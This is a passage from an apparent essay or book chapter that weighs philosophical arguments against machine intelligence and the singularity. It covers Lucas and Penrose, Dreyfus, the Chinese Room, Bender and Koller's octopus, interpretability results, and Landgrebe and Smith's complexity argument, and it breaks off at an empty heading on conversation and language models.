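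None of this refutes Lucas, who accepted that machines could produce many truths of arithmetic "far better than human beings can". His argument concerns a sentence that a given formal system cannot prove. If Lean's rules are consistent, no model can prove Lean's own Gödel sentence in Lean, however many other theorems it proves there.

The mistakes don't help Lucas's argument either. A model that sometimes contradicts itself is not a consistent system, so the theorem doesn't limit what it can assert. If the model outputs only what Lean accepts, the theorem applies again, but people have no advantage over the model. Mathematicians believe that Lean's rules are consistent because the rules make sense to them and years of use have revealed no contradiction. A language model can give the same reasons, but neither it nor the mathematicians can turn those reasons into a proof inside Lean.

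The results do count against Penrose's wider claims. His case against an unknowable algorithm rested on plausibility, and he doubted that AI researchers could produce one by "bottom-up" methods such as training neural networks. He also held that mathematical understanding is beyond computation, and Feferman, too, thought that machines could not share the understanding that leads mathematicians to their proofs. If research mathematics needed such understanding, computers should be poor at finding original proofs, yet computation alone found the original proofs that Lean has checked. The models learned from mathematics written by people, as a defender can point out, but human mathematicians learn that way too, and using what one has learned to prove something new was supposed to require understanding.

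Lucas's argument would be a weak objection to the singularity even if it succeeded. He called the question that defeats the machine "niggling, even trivial". Feferman reports that logicians can carry out most everyday mathematics in fairly weak formal systems. He also reports that a system no stronger, in the relevant sense, than Peano Arithmetic is apparently enough for all the mathematics that science uses. A machine whose only defect was that it could not prove its own Gödel sentence could therefore still do science and engineering, including designing better machines.

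## Arguments from bodily skill and common sense

While Lucas and Penrose looked for the limits of machines in mathematics, where rules are most explicit, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus looked in everyday life, where people can rarely say what rules they follow. For example, a guest clearing up a friend's kitchen after dinner might stack the greasy plates so that they won't slide, throw away the paper napkins except the one with a phone number on it, and leave the half-full glass of someone who has gone outside to take a call. She could state only a few rules for what she did, and each would have exceptions.

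Abilities like hers might show that no machine following explicit rules about plates and glasses can match people, that no machine without a body can, or that no machine can at all. Only the last conclusion would rule out the first step toward the singularity. The other two would restrict how engineers could reach that step.

### Four assumptions in early AI

Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, examined the AI programs of his time, which stored facts as symbols and manipulated them by rules. He thought that researchers stayed confident, despite poor results, because they made four assumptions:

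1. Biological: neurons work like on/off switches, so the brain processes information in discrete steps.
2. Psychological: the mind applies formal rules to pieces of information, whether or not people notice.
3. Epistemological: formal rules can capture any orderly behaviour, and a computer can use those rules to reproduce it.
4. Ontological: everything that matters for intelligent behaviour consists of separate facts whose meaning doesn't depend on the situation.

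Dreyfus challenged the biological assumption, that the brain works digitally, by citing evidence that neurons also carry information in continuous quantities, such as their firing rate. He added that even a digital brain might be a randomly connected network, which would not support attempts to reproduce intelligence by writing rules.

The psychological and epistemological assumptions are easy to confuse. A cyclist stays upright by winding along a series of curves, and a physicist can write a formula for how sharp the curves must be at each speed. The psychological assumption is that her brain uses this formula, but that doesn't follow from the fact that the formula describes what she achieves. Someone who accepts this point could still make the epistemological assumption that the formula can be used to program a robot to ride.

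Dreyfus replied to that hope by questioning the ontological assumption. A rule such as "remove the glasses people have finished with" needs another rule for recognising when someone has finished, and that rule needs others. The chain of rules can end only at facts that mean the same in every situation, and he doubted that there were any. A half-full glass, for example, means something different beside a plate than beside the sink. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky had guessed that 100,000 facts would be enough for sensible behaviour in ordinary situations, and a million for great intelligence. Dreyfus thought the number was irrelevant because people don't understand a kitchen by storing facts about it.

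He also conceded that if the nervous system obeys physical laws, a digital computer could in principle simulate it. He answered that such a computer would be solving equations about chemistry, not reasoning about the world, and that the calculation might be physically impossible. For the second point he cited Hans Bremermann's estimate that no system can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram. That limit is vastly higher than Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power, so it would matter only if a simulation had to include an astronomical amount of physical detail. The argument therefore counts against a way of programming computers but leaves open what computers can do.

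### Skill as know-how

In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, a new edition of his book, Dreyfus (1992) added an account of skill that he owed to his brother Stuart. A beginner at chess applies rules about features that anyone can identify, such as the number of pieces on each side. With experience, the player notices features that depend on the position, such as a weakness around the king, and later sees the position as heading towards a certain outcome. A grandmaster usually sees the right move at once and calculates only to check it. Dreyfus found no reason to think that the beginner's rules were still at work unconsciously, and compared them to training wheels, which people stop using once they can cycle.

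Introspection can't settle this, since people may be unaware of most of what their brains do. Defenders of rules also asked what else could produce intelligent behaviour. The Dreyfus brothers suggested that the brain might store something like holograms of past situations, but Hubert Dreyfus later called this idea unconvincing. He found a better answer in artificial neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules.

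One such network, NETtalk, learned to read English text aloud. Researchers trained it several times from different random starting points and found no consistent set of features across the runs. He took this as evidence that a skill doesn't require a theory of its subject. But in 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, had developed internal signals for many concepts that human players use, including threats to the king. A network can apparently learn part of a theory without anyone programming it in.

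Dreyfus's 1972 version of the argument gave the body a central place. Someone who expects water but sips milk is briefly disoriented and tastes neither. The details, such as whether the milk is sour, fall into place only once she guesses "milk". Dreyfus concluded that people begin with a vague expectation of the whole, which gives the parts their meaning, and that this expectation belongs to the body. It also transfers from one limb or sense to another, so someone with her hands full can close a cupboard with her elbow. He argued that a digital computer has to start from details with a fixed meaning and assemble the whole from them.

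Large language models are a counterexample to that last claim. They run on digital computers, and they represent each word differently depending on the words around it, so the context helps determine what the parts mean. A machine can do this without a body, even if a body contributes something to perception.

### Deciding what is relevant

A guest in a kitchen ignores almost everything there, such as the dust on the shelf and the colour of the tiles, but she would notice an open window if it began to rain. A program working from stored facts would have to classify the situation, search for facts that might be relevant, and work out which of them are.

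This difficulty grew out of the frame problem in AI research. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes asked how a program that reasons in logic can represent everything an action leaves unchanged. Moving a plate doesn't change the colour of the walls, for example, but someone has to tell the program so. Logicians later found workable solutions to this technical version. Philosophers use the same name for the wider problem of how a reasoner finds what is relevant without first examining everything that isn't.

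Dreyfus describes the wider problem as circular. To identify which features of a situation matter, a program has to classify the situation. To do that, it has to compare the situation with relevant past ones, which requires already having identified the features that matter. He also noticed that a database gets slower as it grows, while people who know more about a subject usually find the relevant point faster.

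He considered whether a program could learn relevance by keeping statistics, and thought there would be too many to manage. A feature may matter only in combination with others, and thirty yes-or-no features already have more than a billion combinations. This is a good objection to a program that keeps a separate record for each combination, but a much weaker one to a neural network, which uses the same connections for many situations and so can respond to combinations that were not in its training data. Whether it responds sensibly has to be tested. The brain doesn't keep a billion separate records either, and he accepted that its mechanisms could in principle be understood and copied in hardware, at least for restricted domains.

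### How the predictions turned out

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for intelligent machines, would fail | Correct: the government ended it in 1992 with little to show in the computer market |
| Cyc, a database of common sense, would fail, and hope for rule-based general intelligence would be over by 2000 | Largely correct: Cyc collected millions of facts and rules but never came close to human common sense |
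| Further progress in recognising ordinary speech was unlikely (1972) | Wrong: phones now do it routinely |
| No kind of program could translate natural language in context (1972) | Wrong: learned systems do, although systems of hand-written rules never did it well |
| Chess programs needed something like a master's sense of promising areas of the board (1972) | Wrong: Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 mainly by searching huge numbers of moves |
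| Substantial progress in brain-inspired learning was highly unlikely in the foreseeable future (1992) | Wrong: such learning transformed AI from 2012 onwards |

Dreyfus was right that hand-written rules would not produce general intelligence, when most of the field disagreed with him, but he was repeatedly wrong about what other methods could do. Seymour Papert, one of the researchers he attacked, had warned about this in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), a reply to an earlier version of the argument. Papert accused him of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as evidence that none could exist.

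In an example from translation, Dreyfus quotes the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who wrote in 1960 that no imaginable program would understand "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child looking for his toy box. A translator has to know that the pen here is a playpen. Bar-Hillel was right that the translation requires knowledge of the world, but language models translate the sentence correctly because they acquire such knowledge from text without anyone listing it.

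### Do learning networks escape the argument?

By 1992 Dreyfus agreed that his objection to rules did not apply to neural networks, but he thought they were as unlikely to succeed as rule-based AI. Programmers of rule-based AI would have to write down everything people understand by being human, while a learning machine would have to resemble people closely enough to generalise from examples as they do.

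He illustrated the danger with a network that the US army supposedly trained to spot tanks hidden in a forest. It did well until someone noticed that the photographs with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise shadows. Nobody has traced this story to a real experiment, but real networks do have this fault. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that networks trained to detect pneumonia could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and often did worse on images from hospitals outside their training data.

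More varied data has reduced this problem without removing it. Early in 2026 people began asking chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and several leading systems advised walking. They focused on the short distance and overlooked the need to get the car there. He had predicted mistakes like this, but he had expected them to be typical. Schuering and Schmid, in *What Can Computers Do Now?*, return to his critique after the success of deep learning and observe that recent advances have exceeded even optimistic forecasts.

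Dreyfus also raised an objection to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The rules of a game determine the reward, but he argued that nobody can write a formula for how satisfactory each action is in ordinary life. People don't need one, he said, because they judge by their needs and emotions. Developers of language models found a partial substitute for such a formula. People compare a model's answers, and a second network learns to predict their preferences and supplies the reward. The machine still depends on human judgement, as Dreyfus said it would, but nobody has to turn that judgement into rules.

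Dreyfus also argued that common sense requires a body, even when somebody learns it from books. Cyc's founder, Douglas Lenat, had used the example "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." A reader knows that "it" is the dog. If the second sentence were "She pressed her nose up against it," "it" would be the window. Dreyfus thought this showed that readers imagine themselves in Mary's place. Opponents cited Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth, couldn't use her hands to read braille, and had learned about the world from books that other people read to her. Dreyfus answered that Madeleine still had a body, feelings and social skills.

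This answer doesn't apply to language models. The first ones had no body and learned only from text, yet by 2019 such models, with some further training, could solve about 90 percent of a standard set of puzzles like Lenat's. People with bodies wrote that text, as a defender of the argument can point out, but this means that a machine can acquire much of common sense second-hand. A machine may still need a body to learn what people never write down.

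Dreyfus did not think that attaching a body to a program would be enough either. He examined two programs by Philip Agre and David Chapman that were inspired by the philosopher Martin Heidegger. They played computer games by responding directly to the situation instead of modeling it, but the programmers had still decided in advance which features could be relevant. Dreyfus returned to this approach in a 2007 paper whose title begins *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*.

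He never ruled out intelligent machines. He saw no reason in principle why people could not build an artificial agent with a body, if its components were sufficiently like those of a human being.

### Fjelland: computers are not in the world

The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland revived the argument in 2020 in *Why General Artificial Intelligence Will Not Be Realized*. His main steps are:

1. Much human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can use it but can't put it into words.
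2. People acquire it by growing up with a body, belonging to a culture and acting on the world.
3. Computers do none of these things.
4. So computers can't acquire general intelligence like that of humans.

He knows that neural networks can learn tacit skills, as they did in the board game Go. But Go is a small world with fixed rules, and he thinks everyday life is different. He adds that data alone doesn't reveal causes. A computer that only observes mornings will find that the cock crows before sunrise, but someone who can silence the cock will find that the sun rises anyway.

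The second step describes how people get their tacit knowledge, but it doesn't show that this is the only way, and language models have since learned a good deal of it from text. The third step is true of a program that only processes stored data, but a robot that practises in kitchens acts on the world and can learn what happens when it pushes a glass. If Fjelland's argument succeeds, it shows that a machine needs a body and perhaps an upbringing. To establish his claim that general intelligence is impossible in principle for computers, he would also have to show that a computer-controlled robot could never have either.

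### Larson: guessing at explanations

In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Erik Larson relies on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between kinds of inference. Deduction derives conclusions from given premises, induction generalises from cases, and abduction guesses at an explanation for a surprising fact. A guest who finds water on the kitchen floor may suspect the dishwasher, a spilled glass or the dog's bowl, then favour the dishwasher because the floor around the bowl is dry.

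Larson argues that people make such guesses constantly, and that AI cannot produce them because it has only deduction and induction. Rule-based programs use deduction, while machine learning uses induction to generalise from data. Nobody knows how to program abduction, so he concludes that progress in present methods does not lead towards general intelligence. The myth in his title is the belief that such machines are inevitable, and he does not claim that they are impossible.

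Larson's argument is weakest where it moves from how engineers train a system to what the trained system can do. Training a language model is a form of induction, because it adjusts the model to predict text. But much of that text consists of people explaining things, and a model that predicts it well has to produce plausible explanations. When asked about the wet floor, current models list the same possible causes and suggest how to check them. Larson could reply that they only repeat familiar explanations, while abduction at its best produces new ones. It is fair to ask for new explanations, though most people's everyday guesses would fail that test too. His argument supports scepticism about rules and simple pattern-matching, but it has no premise about bodies and gives no reason to think that machines in general can't guess well.

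### Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman: uses that no list contains

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman reached a stronger conclusion in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). They begin with affordances, the opportunities that things offer to an agent with a goal. A baking tray is for baking, but someone could also use it to carry glasses, cover a bowl or keep the cat out of the pantry. The uses of an object have no definite number or natural order, and nobody can deduce one use from another, so no list made in advance could contain them all.

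They argue that an algorithm works within a set of possibilities that its programmer has defined, so it can't find a use outside that set. Organisms can find such uses because they build and maintain themselves and so have goals of their own, which make some things in their surroundings good or bad for them. The three authors conclude that AI can't reach general intelligence as long as it consists of algorithms, even if the program is given a robot body.

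However, a program doesn't need a list of its possible results. A few rules of grammar generate more sentences than anyone could write down. Similarly, a robot doesn't need an entry for "tray as glass-carrier" if it can predict that a flat, rigid object will hold eight glasses. Its motor commands are fixed in advance, as are the muscles the guest can move, but neither limits what an action can be good for. In an experiment OpenAI published in 2019, simulated agents playing hide-and-seek learned to climb onto boxes and "surf" on them over walls. The designers hadn't known that their simulation allowed this.

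A defender could answer that the designers had still fixed the simulated world and the aim of the game. The real world is richer, but a robot's sensors give it access to that richness, as an animal's senses do. The point about goals is more persuasive, since the agents had the goal of hiding only because people rewarded them for it. But a machine whose goals came from people could still do any task they gave it, including designing better machines. If the argument worked, it would rule out every computer program but not artificial organisms that don't run on algorithms. It doesn't rule out programs, however, because a method can exist without a list.

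### Robots in kitchens

Machines lag furthest behind people in physical work, as we would expect if bodily skill is the real obstacle. AI systems can now prove new theorems, but no robot on sale can take over an ordinary household's chores.

In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, researchers tested robot-control programs on 50 household tasks in a detailed simulation. The winning team scored 26 percent, including credit for partly completed tasks. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid home robot. When a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried Neo, a person was controlling it remotely, and the robot took about five minutes to put three items into a dishwasher.

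The Neo test also shows why poor results in housework are ambiguous. The operator had common sense and knew where a cup belongs, so a lack of common sense didn't make the robot slow. Its hands, its sense of touch and the way the operator had to control it were at least part of the problem. Better machinery could improve such robots without any advance in intelligence.

Physical Intelligence, an American company, reported in April 2025 that robots running its π0.5 system could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, although they still made mistakes. The system did better in new homes as it was trained on more homes, and with about a hundred it did nearly as well as a system trained in the test home itself. Later that year another of the company's systems, which had improved through practice and human correction, made espresso drinks for 13 hours. In January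 2026 the company Figure showed a humanoid robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in about four minutes without human control. Demonstrations selected by a manufacturer show that a robot can do a task, but not how often it fails.

Driving is the physical skill in which machines have gone furthest outside the laboratory. By the summer of 2025, Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles on public roads without a driver, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a computer can't cope with an open situation. But when a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many of the cars stopped and blocked traffic. They could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for confirmation to remote staff, and the blackout produced more requests than the staff could quickly answer.

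Two explanations could account for why machines are better at proving theorems than at clearing a table. Critics in the tradition of Dreyfus say physical skill depends on something that only a living body provides. Most roboticists say robots lack good hands and enough data, since people have published trillions of words but very few recordings of the forces in their fingers. Robots have performed better when trained in a hundred homes rather than one, which favours the roboticists' explanation. The critics' explanation would become more plausible if robots had hands as good as a person's and vastly more experience, and still failed in unfamiliar kitchens.

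## The Chinese Room and the difference between performance and understanding

Dreyfus and his successors looked for tasks that a machine would fail at. The philosopher John Searle instead imagined a program that succeeds completely, and argued that it would still understand nothing. His thought experiment, the Chinese Room, is one of the best-known arguments against thinking machines. It concerns only whether a machine understands, so even if the argument is sound, machines could match and surpass people at every task.

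### The room

Searle wrote *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) in response to a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but people who hear it say he didn't, because they know how restaurants work. Schank's program could give the same answer because its programmers had supplied a "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Some AI researchers claimed that such programs literally understood the stories.

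Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook that tells him how to match characters by their shapes and which ones to hand back. He doesn't know that the batches are a script, a story and some questions, that the rulebook is a program, or that the characters he hands back are answers. The rules are so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's.

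Searle also receives stories and questions in English, and answers those equally well. To the people outside, both sets of answers look the same, but he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. He argues that a computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

In 1984 he gave the general argument three premises, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out roughly like this:

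1. Programs are syntax: they deal with symbols only by their form.
2. Minds have meaning: thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax alone is not enough for meaning.

It follows that running a program is not enough for having a mind. The room is meant to establish the third premise. Critics also dispute the first, because although a program on paper is only symbols, a running computer is a physical machine whose states cause other states. Chalmers parodied the argument by applying it to baking: recipes are syntax, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough for making a cake. Searle could answer that a recipe specifies flour and heat, while a program can run on almost anything. He therefore needs to show that understanding depends on the material a program runs on.

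### Systems, robots and simulated brains

According to the "systems reply", the man in the room is only one part of a larger system, which includes the rulebook and his notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Several critics think that two minds would then share one head. The philosopher David Cole suggests asking the room, in Chinese, how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. The answers would not describe Searle, and would express memories and opinions that he doesn't have. If anyone understands the questions, it is the second mind. Searle objects that the only reason to believe in a second mind is that the answers are good, and whether good answers prove understanding is the point in dispute. Searle can't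 infer from his own ignorance that nothing in the system understands, but his critics haven't shown that anything does.

In the "robot reply", the computer has cameras and arms, so that its symbol for hamburgers has some connection with hamburgers. Searle answers that a camera would only send in more symbols. He could sit inside the robot, receiving numbers from the camera and sending out numbers that move the legs, without knowing the robot existed. He adds that anyone who makes this reply already concedes that handling symbols is not enough for understanding.

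The philosopher Jerry Fodor granted Searle's point about the original room but answered that a man shuffling symbols inside a robot may be the wrong kind of link between the symbols and the world. Many philosophers hold that a word or thought gets its meaning from the right causal connection with the thing it is about. On their theories, a robot's symbol could mean "hamburger" even if nobody inside the robot knew it. Searle rejects these theories because he ties meaning to consciousness, so the two sides disagree about what meaning is, which the thought experiment can't settle.

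Supporters of the brain-simulator reply imagine a program that reproduces every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaces the program with a man who opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He thinks neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because the network copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to cause mental states.

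This answer is weaker than the one about the original room. Searle could report from his own experience that he didn't understand Chinese in that room, but nobody can give such a report for a network of pipes. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, who agreed with him about the original room, pointed out that no neuron understands English although a whole brain does. They compared him to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but their frequency is far too low for the eye to detect.

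The Chinese Room would be very slow. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, performs roughly 350 billion arithmetic operations for each word or piece of a word it produces. A person doing one operation per second would need about 11,000 years to do the same. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that slowness is no obstacle to understanding, and he may be right. But people have no experience of anything like this process, so their intuitions about it are poor evidence.

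The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus on whether Searle's argument is sound. In a 2020 survey of academic philosophers, 67 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that the room doesn't understand Chinese, and 18 percent towards the view that it does. A philosopher can agree with Searle about the room and still reject his wider conclusion, as Fodor and the Churchlands did.

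Searle's conclusion is also narrower than people often assume. He denies only that running the right program could be enough by itself to make a machine think. He says that a machine could obviously think, since brains are machines, and that an artificial device with the same causal powers as a brain would think too, perhaps even one with a different chemistry.

### Why performance is enough for an explosion

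Searle assumes that the program's answers are as good as a person's. He also discusses a robot whose behaviour nobody could distinguish from a human's, and says that people would rightly credit it with a mind until they learned that it ran on a program. He doesn't show that such a program or robot is possible, but he doesn't object to the idea. A human-level machine, defined by how well it does cognitive tasks, requires only this kind of performance.

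Alan Turing provided a simple example of performance without understanding in 1948, when he described a chess program that a person could carry out by hand. Someone following the instructions might not know that chess exists, but the moves would be just as good.

The same is true of engineering. If a machine designs a faster chip and the chip works, the next machine will run faster whether or not anything understood the design. Good's loop needs only a series of designs that work, so Chalmers can measure intelligence by behaviour alone. To show that the loop would fail, a critic would have to argue that some step in designing machines requires understanding. Searle can't argue this, because his thought experiment assumes that a program with no understanding could do everything that people use understanding to do.

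That assumption creates a puzzle about evolution. Natural selection acts on behaviour, so if creatures without understanding could behave just as well, it is hard to see why understanding evolved. Searle could answer that brains happen to produce intelligent behaviour through understanding, as birds happen to fly by flapping. This answer is reasonable, and it allows that machines could produce the same behaviour by other means.

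Searle nevertheless drew a conclusion about how machines would behave in his 2014 review of Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes him as writing that superintelligent computers have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", and that their rising up to kill people is therefore "not a real danger". The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) also quotes his assurance that people need not fear computers "intentionally setting out on their own to destroy us".

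If only conscious beings can have intentions, and computers are not conscious, then computers will never destroy anyone intentionally, but they might still do so unintentionally. A heat-seeking missile has no motives, yet it follows an aircraft that turns. How dangerous a machine is depends on which actions its program selects and what it can carry out, and the Chinese Room argument limits neither.

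### The octopus and the parrot

Two computational linguists, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, claimed in 2020 that a lack of understanding would show in performance. They defined meaning as the relation between the form of language, such as marks on a page, and what a speaker uses it to communicate. They argued that a system that learns only from form has no access to what speakers are communicating and so cannot learn meaning.

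In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders, pretending to be the other. It does well at small talk. Then the islander says that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with only some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus would have no useful reply, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

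Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller made predictions about behaviour. They gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the words "Three plus five equals" and got wrong continuations. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any language model that learns from text alone. GPT-3 appeared in the same year as their paper and, after seeing a few examples, solved practically all two-digit additions and about 80 percent of three-digit ones. Current models also give sensible advice about bears and sticks.

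A defender could point out that the octopus had overheard only two people's messages, far less text than a language model learns from. But that would make the octopus's problem a shortage of text, not a lack of contact with the world. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, therefore separates the prediction that models without contact with the world will get facts about it wrong from the claim that learning from form cannot "in principle" lead to meaning. GPT-3's success at arithmetic counts against the prediction but can't refute the claim about meaning. If meaning is more than correct use, no behaviour could refute that claim. Bender and Koller also allowed that training on images, or on computer code together with its results, might supply meaning, and today's leading models train on images as well as text.

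In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" for language models. The phrase expressed their view that a language model stitches together sequences of words from its training data according to probability, without reference to meaning. Most of their paper was about other problems, including the energy used in training and the prejudices in text from the Internet.

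Guerzhoy interprets this as comparing language models to a much older method, the n-gram model, which predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words. An n-gram model that looks back only ten symbols provably can't add two twenty-digit numbers, because most of the digits it needs fall outside that range. If language models were just large n-gram models, they could never reach human level. But they process thousands of words together, and researchers have since looked inside them to see what they do with those words.

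### What researchers found inside the models

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network of the same type as a language model to predict the next move in records of Othello games. The records listed only the moves, and nobody gave the network the rules or showed it a board. It still learned to make legal moves almost every time, and the researchers could read the colour of the disc on each square from its internal activity. When they altered this activity as if a disc had changed colour, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. It was therefore using an internal model of the board to choose its moves.

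Similar results exist for models trained on ordinary text. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that they could estimate a place's latitude and longitude from a language model's internal activity when it processed the place's name. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked one of the company's models for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered Austin, and the researchers found internal signals for Texas at an intermediate step. When they replaced these signals with those for California, the model answered Sacramento.

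These internal models can also be badly wrong. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on directions for taxi rides in New York, and it learned to give valid directions almost every time. But the street map they reconstructed from its output contained many impossible streets, and when they forced it to make even rare detours, its success rate fell to about two-thirds. Good performance on familiar problems therefore doesn't prove that a network's internal model is accurate.

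The evidence refutes the strong version of the parrot comparison, since at least some networks represent what their training data describes and use those representations to produce answers. It doesn't refute Searle, who would say that an internal map of Othello is just more symbols, meaningful only to the researchers who interpret them. For the singularity, the accuracy of the map matters more than whether it means anything to the network, because an inaccurate map leads to mistakes.

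### Consciousness and living bodies

Searle thought that consciousness was a biological process, like digestion, and that simulating it would not produce it, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. The comparison doesn't settle the matter, because simulating some things does produce them. A simulated calculator, for example, really adds. Chalmers thinks consciousness is like the calculator in this way, and that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would have the important inner aspects of a mind as well as the behaviour.

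The neuroscientist Anil Seth defended the biological view in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025). He argues that what a brain does can't be separated from what it is made of in the way that a program can be separated from the computer it runs on. A brain constantly predicts and regulates the state of its own body, and he thinks feelings and the sense of being a self arise from this regulation. The regulation keeps the organism alive, and each cell also has to maintain itself. On this view, consciousness may depend on being alive. If it does, a language model would not become conscious just by becoming more capable. He regards this view as plausible but unproven, and doesn't rule out consciousness in artificial systems that are much more like living things.

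The evidence doesn't yet show which of these views is right. Every creature that people confidently regard as conscious is alive, but each also has a brain that processes information in complicated ways, so the examples can't show which matters. Some research on anaesthesia suggests that people lose consciousness when the flow of information between brain regions breaks down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if consciousness is based on information flow, this would favour Searle's opponents, but these experiments only involve living brains.

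Seth's argument is about consciousness, not intelligence. He insists that the two are different, and that people connect them mainly because they go together in humans. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, by contrast, used the nature of living things to argue that there is a limit to what algorithms can do. If Seth is right, machines could still design their successors, surpass people and transform the world without experiencing any of it.

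Much of what makes the prospect attractive would be missing. *Losing the Future*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a far future in which a superintelligence has enclosed the stars to harvest their energy and there may be nothing conscious left. Kurzweil's hope that people will merge with their machines would also be in doubt. If consciousness requires living tissue, a person who replaced her brain with software would die and leave behind something that talked like her and remembered her life.

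## The argument that the mind is too complex to model

Searle was willing to imagine a program that does everything a person can do. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that nobody could ever write one. Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company, Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, and they think that mathematics itself stands in the way. Their argument runs roughly like this:

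1. Human intelligence is an ability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system.
2. To build a machine that equals it, engineers would need a mathematical model of that system, good enough to predict its behaviour and able to run on a computer.
3. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
4. So no machine will ever equal human intelligence, and there will be no singularity.

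Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, so in their view faster computers and more time wouldn't help. This is a much stronger claim than Allen and Greaves's complexity brake, which concerned only the pace of research. It also differs from Penrose's claim that the brain does something non-computable. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) say that a complex system's dynamics may well be computable once somebody knows them, but they deny that anyone could find the equations for a brain or measure the starting state of its roughly 10^26 interacting particles.

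### Seven marks of a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems, such as the weather, with "logic systems", whose behaviour people can predict from explicit equations. A nuclear reactor is a logic system while it works normally, but becomes a complex one when it gets out of control. The philosopher Jonathan Simon explains their seven marks of a complex system in a review of their book (Simon, *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, 2023).

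| Mark | In the weather |
|---|---|
| Change and evolution | Clouds, fronts and storms form, merge and vanish, so the list of parts keeps changing |
| Element-dependent interactions | Vapour, ice crystals and dust each affect the air in their own way |
| Force overlay | Gravity makes cold air sink while electrical forces between molecules control freezing and evaporation |
| Non-ergodicity | Averages from one period may not hold in the next, for example when the climate warms |
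| Drivenness | Sunlight keeps adding energy, so the air never settles down |
| Context-dependence | The air constantly exchanges heat and water with oceans, forests and cities |
| Chaos | Tiny differences today become large ones within weeks |

Chaos is the main obstacle to long-range weather forecasts. If forecast errors doubled every day and a half and nothing limited them, they would grow about a millionfold in 30 days, so an undetectable difference in temperature could decide whether it rains. Measuring today's weather ten times as accurately would keep forecasts useful for only about five more days. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues found a similar gain in 2019 using detailed weather models, and put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks.

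A process is ergodic if watching one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each coin toss multiplies a gambler's money by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average across many gamblers grows by 5 percent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a gambler who wins half her tosses loses about 5 percent a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. If everyone starts with $100, the expected average after 100 rounds is about $13,000, while the typical gambler has about 50 cents.

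The gamble is a problem for their argument, however, because a line of code can simulate it exactly. They have written that any one of the seven marks makes a system complex, and by that rule the gamble is a complex system with a perfect model. They warn that such a simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, but then something besides non-ergodicity must make those systems impossible to model.

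A system can be modelled well even if its equations have no exact solution. There is no general formula for the paths of three or more bodies that attract one another, yet NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft collected samples from an asteroid 200 million miles away and brought them back. Simon cites this success as a reason to doubt that good enough approximations are impossible in principle. In a longer paper, though, he grants for the sake of argument that some complex systems can't be modelled adequately (Simon, *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, 2024).

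### Conversation and language models

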